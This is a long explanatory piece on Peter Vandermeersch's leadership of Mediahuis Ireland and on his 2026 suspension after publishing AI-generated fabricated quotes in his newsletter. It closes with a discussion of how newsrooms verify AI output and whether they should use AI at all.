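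Current and former employees said Mediahuis Ireland was reluctant to invest in original reporting and preferred to spend elsewhere, particularly on podcasts, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026). The Irish Times is the company's main competitor and did not name the employees, but the 2024 hiring fits their account. But Vandermeersch told Brooker that podcasts brought in 10 to 12% of digital income in 2025, up from about 3% a year earlier. The most successful, Crime World, grew out of the reporting of Nicola Tallant of the Sunday World.

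Some people in the newsrooms were unhappy, but Sam McBride, Northern Ireland editor of the Belfast Telegraph, said he had some hope for the first time in his newspaper career that the business would last. He said his bosses kept asking where it would be in five or ten years (Tobitt, 2025, *Mediahuis Ireland reaches 100,000 digital subscriber milestone*).

### The end of the weekday paper

In September 2022 the company decided to sell its last printing plant, in Newry, and from January 2023 other firms, including The Irish Times, printed all its papers. That April Vandermeersch predicted on RTÉ radio that printed weekday newspapers would last another seven to ten years. Asked whether printed papers had a future, he said that, speaking as the head of a printing company, he didn't think so, according to The Irish Times' *Daily printed newspapers will disappear within next decade, says Mediahuis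 Ireland boss* (2023). He thought a Saturday, Sunday or weekly paper would probably survive, much as he had predicted in 2009. He said he would worry only if journalism disappeared.

The best reply came two days later in The Irish Times business column. *Future of print newspapers laid out in stark terms* (2023) agreed that journalism mattered more than paper, but doubted that anyone could separate the two so neatly, since losing the weekday editions would also affect the journalism. Vandermeersch himself later supplied evidence for this when he told Brooker in June 2025 that print advertising was still up to five times as important to the company as digital advertising. Ending the weekday papers would save printing and delivery costs, but the company would also lose much of that advertising.

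The regional papers worried him most. In 2020 he admitted that they were the only one of his ten priorities for his first months that he had not got round to, but said Mediahuis did not buy papers to close them. By 2023 he was calling them endangered. The Kerryman sold between 6,000 and 8,000 copies, against about 100,000 for the Saturday Irish Independent. He wanted local news to move to the national website, as it had at Mediahuis in Belgium. He asked for government support such as lower VAT but was wary of direct funding, because "funding means control", according to RTÉ's *Printing of daily papers to be phased out*.

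Press reports between 2020 and 2026 put the number of regional titles at between nine and thirteen, but the counts rise as well as fall, so they don't show whether the papers shrank. By 2025 the more expensive Irish Independent subscription included digital copies of 13 local papers, and Vandermeersch said local stories were among those that persuaded readers to subscribe.

### A hundred thousand subscribers

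Judged by the number of subscribers, he did what he had promised.

| Date | Online subscribers | Forecast or target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2020 | 8,500 | 150 to 1,250 | Vandermeersch; The Currency |
| April 2020 | 22,000 | 5,000 to 7,000 by the end of 2020 | Vandermeersch; The Currency |
| End of 2021 | 50,000 | – | Brooker |
| April 2023 | 70,000 | – | RTÉ |
| June 2025 | 100,000 | 100,000 by 2025 | Brooker; RTÉ |

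But Vandermeersch had said in 2023 that 100,000 subscribers was probably not ambitious enough, and that replacing the people who bought a printed paper would take 200,000 to 250,000 within five to seven years. The company's next target is 200,000 by 2030, the bottom of that range. He told Brooker that not reaching it in a market of seven million people would be a failure. The company added about 14,000 subscribers a year between April 2023 and June 2025, and now needs to add about 20,000 a year to meet the target.

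Price is the harder problem. In 2025 the basic Irish Independent subscription had a listed full price of €1.90 a week, less than the €2.50 he had announced five years before. If all 100,000 subscribers had paid that much, the sum would have been:

100,000 × €1.90 × 52 = €9.88 million a year

That is about €29,000 for each of the 338 editorial staff the company had before the cuts of 2024, if none of it went to anyone else. Some readers paid more for a fuller package, but others were on introductory offers, and he said that 70 to 80% of those who joined on a €1 offer left when the price rose. He said average revenue per subscriber ought to be twice what it was, and he hoped readers would pay up to €22 a month within a couple of years.

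The company's profits are hard to interpret. When he left, Marketing.ie's *Vandermeersch to exit Mediahuis (I)* credited him with its first profit since the takeover, put the figure for 2023 at €1.3 million, and noted that nobody outside the company knew whether 100,000 subscribers were enough to sustain it. But the company had already reported a pre-tax profit of €15.5 million for 2020, after a loss of €13.8 million in 2019. Most of that turnaround came from reversing earlier write-downs of its assets, which brings in no cash, according to Business Post's *Mediahuis Ireland reports €15.5m profit for 2020 after reversing impairment charges*. *Fit to Print?*, in the satirical magazine The Phoenix, attributed the return to profit to the cuts. They must have contributed, but it is impossible to say how much without fuller accounts.

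### The fellowship and the newsletter

In August 2025 Mediahuis announced that Sheena Peirse, who had run the customer side of the Irish company, would succeed Vandermeersch as chief executive on 1 October. He would become the group's fellow for "Journalism and Society", tasked with keeping its journalistic mission relevant and "acting as a unifying force in an increasingly polarised society", according to the Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis Ireland names its next chief executive*. The Phoenix wished him luck and joked that the title should be in Latin. The subjects he listed for himself included trust, press freedom, the future of local journalism and the responsible use of AI in newsrooms.

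That October he started a free newsletter, Press and Democracy, and wrote roughly two pieces a week for it. Many were about language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which words are likely to come next, and it writes by adding one likely piece of text after another. This makes it fluent at summarising and answering questions. It also means that a model can write a plausible quotation and attribute it to a professor who never said it.

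He set out his position most fully in *Journalism is at a crossroads*, a piece on the state of the press in 2025 that NRC also ran in Dutch. Journalists feared what AI would do inside their newsrooms, but he thought the greater danger was outside, where AI could produce unlimited, unchecked material that looked like news. In another early piece he wrote that "the future of truth itself" was at stake, along with the future of the media.

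Vandermeersch argued that AI companies should help pay for the journalism they depend on. They had trained their models on decades of it, usually without permission. If they kept using it without paying, he said, publishers could not afford reporters, and fewer people would be left to check facts. Some publishers had signed licensing deals and others had gone to court, and Mediahuis was considering both, according to Business Post's *Irish Independent publisher mulls licensing deal with ChatGPT owner*.

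Vandermeersch argued, for another purpose, that investigative reporting produces new facts, which no machine can do. By that reasoning, an AI company that already has the archives would still need next year's reporting for its models to cover next year's scandals. A bigger weakness in his case is that the payments can protect the truth only if publishers spend them on reporters, and his own staff in Dublin doubted that he had spent the money he had that way.

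He advised newsrooms to show how they know what they report. He thought readers surrounded by fabricated quotes and doctored images had no reason to take a newspaper's word for anything, so openness about sources and methods was the only way to regain authority. "Show the process," he wrote, arguing that young readers should be able to see how journalists verify a story. The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* quoted this and several similar passages, including one saying that a credible newsroom has to invest in time and scepticism.

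Vandermeersch thought AI could sort documents, transcribe interviews, compare sources and summarise dense reports, freeing journalists to find sources, make judgements and confront people in power. Mediahuis had taken a similar position while he was chief executive in Dublin. In 2023 it adopted an AI framework of seven principles, including transparency and human intervention (Majid, 2023, *How Mediahuis is easing generative AI into its newsrooms*). Trui Lanckriet, the group's director of data, called it a direction more than a set of prohibitions and said newsrooms kept a lot of freedom. Under the company's guidelines, journalists should verify information and make sure that direct quotes are the words a person actually spoke.

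The columnist who collected those passages in The Irish Times argued that the only responsible choice for newsrooms is not to use AI, because journalists depend on verification and machines are incapable of it. He also suspected that executives who explore responsible use are looking for jobs to cut. That suspicion is understandable after two rounds of redundancies in Dublin, but a ban seems too sweeping, since a reporter can check an AI transcript against the recording in minutes.

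A reporter who asks a language model to summarise a long report does so to avoid reading it, but can be sure the summary is right only by reading the report. Human oversight, the rule that a person checks the output before publication, therefore takes up most of the time the summary saved. Vandermeersch included summaries in his list of useful tasks without discussing this problem. He was relying on them himself for the newsletter, where some of the quotes turned out to be false.

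## The fabricated quotes and the suspension of March 2026

In early March 2026 Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, contacted the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and Columbia University's Tow Center, which researches digital journalism. He had found a Dutch write-up of CJR's issue Journalism 2050 and suspected that AI had introduced mistakes. Vandermeersch wrote the piece, which quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, including the Columbia professor Emily Bell. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes the discovery.

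Van den Bos was reporting for NRC, which Vandermeersch had edited for nine years. He looked for the quotes in the sources Vandermeersch had named, such as news articles and scientific studies. When a quote was missing, he searched elsewhere in case only the reference was wrong. Because someone might have said the words at an unrecorded event, NRC also asked the people quoted. Van den Bos put the problem to Vandermeersch before publishing.

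NRC published the results on 19 March. It had found dozens of quotes that did not appear in the publications Vandermeersch cited, in 15 of the 53 posts on his Dutch and English blogs. Seven people confirmed that they had not said the words there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else, according to passages from NRC's article quoted in The Irish Times. These denials are the strongest part of the evidence, because for the remaining quotes NRC showed only that the source was wrong, and there is a small chance that somebody once said some of them.

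The Journalism 2050 post is the clearest case. According to CJR, none of the eight experts appeared anywhere in the project, although Bell co-hosts its podcast. Vandermeersch quoted Bell as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether this was hers, she replied: "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot." She spent some time looking for anything similar she might have said. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, pointed her to a speech by someone else. The speech quoted her on another subject, but a less careful person could have taken it for the source.

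The Irish Times thought the sentence had the marks of AI writing because it was plausible on the surface and clearly inane, but admitted that media executives talked like this long before AI. That may be part of why nobody noticed, since a sentence about immersive understanding doesn't stand out in a newsletter on the future of journalism.

### From summary to quotation

Vandermeersch responded the same day. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he wrote that he had been "enthusiastic" and had wanted to experiment extensively with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's NotebookLM. He used them to summarise reports, trusted the summaries, and put words from them into the newsletter as direct quotes from real people. He called this falling into "the trap of hallucinations".

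A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. Even when a model summarises a report, it writes new text instead of copying sentences. Summaries of reports on journalism often quote experts, and writing on that subject often mentions Bell. A model is therefore likely to produce a quote attributed to her, whether or not she is in the report. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, and NotebookLM works from documents the user supplies, which makes accurate quotes more likely but does not guarantee them.

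This explains how a false quote can get into a summary, but not fully how the quotes got into the newsletter, because Vandermeersch gave two accounts of that. In one, the models produced "irresistible quotes" and he used them without checking. In the other, he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and some of them reflected his own interpretation of what people had said. The Irish Times pointed out that the difference matters. If a model invented the quotes, he failed to verify them, but if he turned a summary of someone's views into direct speech, he broke a second rule and the software was not at fault. He declined to comment further when the paper contacted him.

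In CJR, Bell objected to the second account, writing that the words "could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist". That seems decisive for the Journalism 2050 post, since Vandermeersch could not have paraphrased people who were not in the project. It is less conclusive for his posts about studies whose authors had at least written on the subject, since he could have garbled a paraphrase of their work. But calling the words a paraphrase would not have fixed much in either case, because a reader would still have believed that Bell held an opinion she found idiotic.

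Vandermeersch also admitted that he had known for months that some quotes were wrong and had not corrected them, which is harder to excuse than his first mistake. According to Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, he first noticed the problem in two articles in 2025. If so, he left the quotes uncorrected for at least eleven weeks, while running a newsletter partly about how news organisations should handle their mistakes. Irish newspapers had reprinted some of the posts, and The Irish Times argued that he had a clear obligation to warn their editors. He has not explained why he didn't. Enthusiasm for a new tool may be the reason for his earlier carelessness, but by his own account that enthusiasm had faded by the time he chose not to disclose the errors.

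Bell thought Vandermeersch's confession could have been "a bit more culpa, and a lot more mea", and that blaming a chatbot offers little accountability. This is partly unfair, because Vandermeersch wrote that the reporter was right, that his own conduct was wrong as well as careless, and that he would probably have written about anyone else who had done the same. But he didn't name the people he had misquoted or list the affected posts, so readers had to go to NRC to learn what was false. He also introduced the trap with the words "Even I", which make the technology sound formidable, although he had skipped an ordinary check that any trainee would know.

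He also left open whether AI had written any of the articles themselves. One reader asked under the post whether AI had written the confession too, because a contrast in it sounded machine-made. A writer who has published fake quotes has to expect such suspicion, but the contrast doesn't prove that AI wrote it, since people wrote such sentences before chatbots did.

### Who suspended whom

Gert Ysebaert, the group's chief executive, said in a statement that evening that "this should never have happened", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. He said Mediahuis had strict rules on AI requiring diligence, human oversight and transparency, and that Vandermeersch had not followed them. The company removed eight of his articles from the Irish Independent's website and app. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph also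 took down the posts they had published. The quotes may still remain online because, as Bell warned, invented quotes are often impossible to remove completely once they are there.

Most of the press reported that Mediahuis had suspended Vandermeersch. Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist over AI-generated quotes in newsletter* quotes Ysebaert as saying that "we" had "decided to temporarily suspend him from his role as Fellow". Vandermeersch wrote that "together with Mediahuis" he had decided to suspend his activities. The Brussels Times' *Former De Standaard editor-in-chief suspended for using AI quotes* (2026) followed his version in its text and the company's in its headline. Both versions can be true if he agreed to something the company would have imposed anyway. The company's is probably closer to what happened, because only an employer can suspend someone, and Ysebaert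 said he was still discussing the matter with Vandermeersch.

Mediahuis did not say how long the suspension would last, only that it would keep talking to him and look at how to avoid such situations. No announcement of his return or departure had surfaced by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether or how the suspension ended.

### Rules without a checker

Mediahuis has a good case that its rules were sound. The Irish Times, its main Irish competitor, called them "a model of clarity". They require journalists to use real quotes, verify facts, and correct mistakes promptly and openly. Vandermeersch broke them when he published the fabricated quotes and again when he left them uncorrected. Mediahuis can also point out that one of its own papers, NRC, exposed him. It would hardly have let NRC publish if it had wanted to protect a former chief executive.

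But the rules relied on writers to apply them, and this writer was one of the most senior people in the group. He presumably ran the newsletter himself. The reprinted articles are more awkward for Mediahuis, because the newspapers that ran them had editors, who had reported to him until the previous autumn. It can't have been easy to ask a former boss where he got a quote. Whether or not any of them thought of asking, it was a freelancer for another paper in the group who checked the quotes.

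De Telegraaf, another Mediahuis paper, had been in trouble a week before. In an article of 5 March it quoted a woman called "Tamara Harema", who said she was helping to charter planes to get Dutch people out of the Middle East. The investigative outlet Bellingcat could find no such flight, and her photo appeared to be AI-generated. The paper eventually removed the photo, DutchNews reported. This failure was different because the fake seems to have come from outside, and a rule about journalists' own use of AI would not have stopped it. But again an outsider did the checking. Two cases in a large group don't show that its newsrooms are careless in general, but they make it harder to blame the whole problem on one man who ignored good rules.

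### Whether checking works, and what it costs

Vandermeersch still believes that AI can help journalism "become better, dig deeper, and be more precise", provided people check what it produces. He says he now uses it to translate, work through documents, and try out ideas, headlines and angles, with "far less naïve trust than before".

The best argument for his position is that a person could easily have prevented the scandal. A reporter with the report open can search it for a quoted sentence in seconds, so checking several dozen quotes would have taken an afternoon at most, spread over five months. Checking does catch such errors, as Van den Bos showed with a much slower method.

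Łukasz Koterba, who wrote about the case for the Polish trade outlet Press, gives an example of more careful use. He began his article, *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*, published on Press.pl on 5 December 2026, by disclosing how he had used AI. He had brainstormed with Claude and ChatGPT, asked them to help find statements and documents, and consulted AI about the language in some of his Dutch and English emails. He checked everything at the source, transcribed his interviews himself and typed every sentence of the article.

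Working like this can still save time. A tool that finds a document is useful even if the reporter then reads every page, and a reporter can reject a bad headline suggestion at a glance. It is doubtful that summaries save time, because searching for a quote will show that the words are in the report, but not whether the summary dropped an important qualification two paragraphs later. Degens (2026), in *Made-up stuff*, a column in Maastricht University's newspaper, described a mild version of this problem. She had asked Google why a Dutch bishop had stepped down. The AI overview was vague, so she spent half an hour reading the newspaper articles it linked to and found that the story was much more complex than she had thought. The links helped her, but the summary didn't save her that half hour. "Working through documents" is therefore the risky item on Vandermeersch's new list, unless he means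 finding the right pages and then reading them.

People who know they should check often don't. Vandermeersch had warned colleagues about this mistake, and The Irish Times recalled that he had written about British newspapers quoting experts who didn't exist. Reviewers and editors also miss problems in other people's work. Dozens of papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, cited publications that did not exist, although reviewers had examined every manuscript, according to De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026). In September the news platform AI Report judged that AI had written 49 of 252 recent opinion pieces in NRC and four other Dutch dailies entirely, and another 57 in part. This surprised the papers' editors, according to Nieuws.nl's *Onderzoek* (2026).

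Neither finding shows that checks fail when people carry them out. A reviewer who judges a paper's argument may never look up its references, and an opinion piece written by AI can be accurate. Judgements about who or what wrote a text can also be wrong. More likely, fluent writing gives people no reason to check. A newsroom can have someone other than the writer check the quotes, but it has to pay for that person's time. Checking a summary this way could easily cost more than reading the report in the first place. Tracing quotes probably wouldn't, and a newspaper should be able to say where its quotes come from anyway.

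### The case for keeping AI out

Fintan O'Toole, the Irish Times columnist who wanted newsrooms to avoid AI altogether, compared a journalist who generates an article with it to a chef who serves a reheated supermarket meal. He thought such an article was phoney even if everything in it was accurate, because the journalist doesn't really know whether it is true. This is a better argument than any count of errors, since it would still hold if the technology improved greatly. It applies fully to Vandermeersch, who wrote about reports he knew from summaries, but not to Koterba, who used AI to find documents and then checked them himself.

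O'Toole also wrote that AI "is not getting more accurate" and is only getting better at making false quotes look plausible. CJR similarly said that problems with AI citations of news, which Tow Center researchers had identified a year earlier, were not improving. Neither supported the claim with a figure for 2026. A proper test would give AI tools the same set of news articles every few months and count the quotes that differ from the originals. Vandermeersch's posts can't show whether accuracy has changed, because he made most of his mistakes within a few months and nobody knows how many accurate quotes the same tools gave him. Language models have improved so much at other tasks that a claim of no progress seems doubtful, though they could have improved at mathematics and programming without becoming equally reliable at quoting people. O'Toole's point about plausibility is more worrying,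 because if false quotes become rarer and more convincing, a busy reporter will have even less reason to check.

In November 2026 the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer adopted a protocol that rejects writing with AI altogether, according to van Bruggen (2026), in *De Groene Amsterdammer wijst schrijven met AI volledig af in nieuw protocol*. A ban is easy to understand and removes the temptation of a ready-made quote. But it relies on the writer's honesty as much as Mediahuis's rules did, and the surprise of the Dutch opinion editors suggests that breaches would be hard to spot. Vandermeersch ignored a rule he had preached himself, so he might not have obeyed a stricter one.

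O'Toole explained the whole affair by a business motive. He suspected that Vandermeersch, as a former newspaper executive, couldn't help thinking about finances, and that exploring the "responsible use of AI in newsrooms" was really "a search for ways to cut more jobs and make higher profits". In the same column he called Vandermeersch sophisticated, cultured and thoughtful, and said that everyone he knew who had worked with Vandermeersch thought very highly of him.

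There is some reason to think this of the company. At the end of November 2026, Mediahuis announced a "transformation plan" under which about 35 people would leave its Belgian titles, including 2.8 full-time-equivalent posts at De Standaard. The Flemish journalists' association objected, according to *Ontslagronde Mediahuis tref 35 werknemers* (Helt, 2026). But a transformation plan can mean many things besides AI, and Mediahuis had been cutting jobs in Ireland since 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The motive also does little to explain the fake quotes, because Vandermeersch was writing a free newsletter and no reporter's job depended on how quickly he finished it. His own explanation, that he was excited by the tools and trusted them too much, fits the first few months better, but neither his explanation nor O'Toole's accounts for why he kept quiet afterwards.
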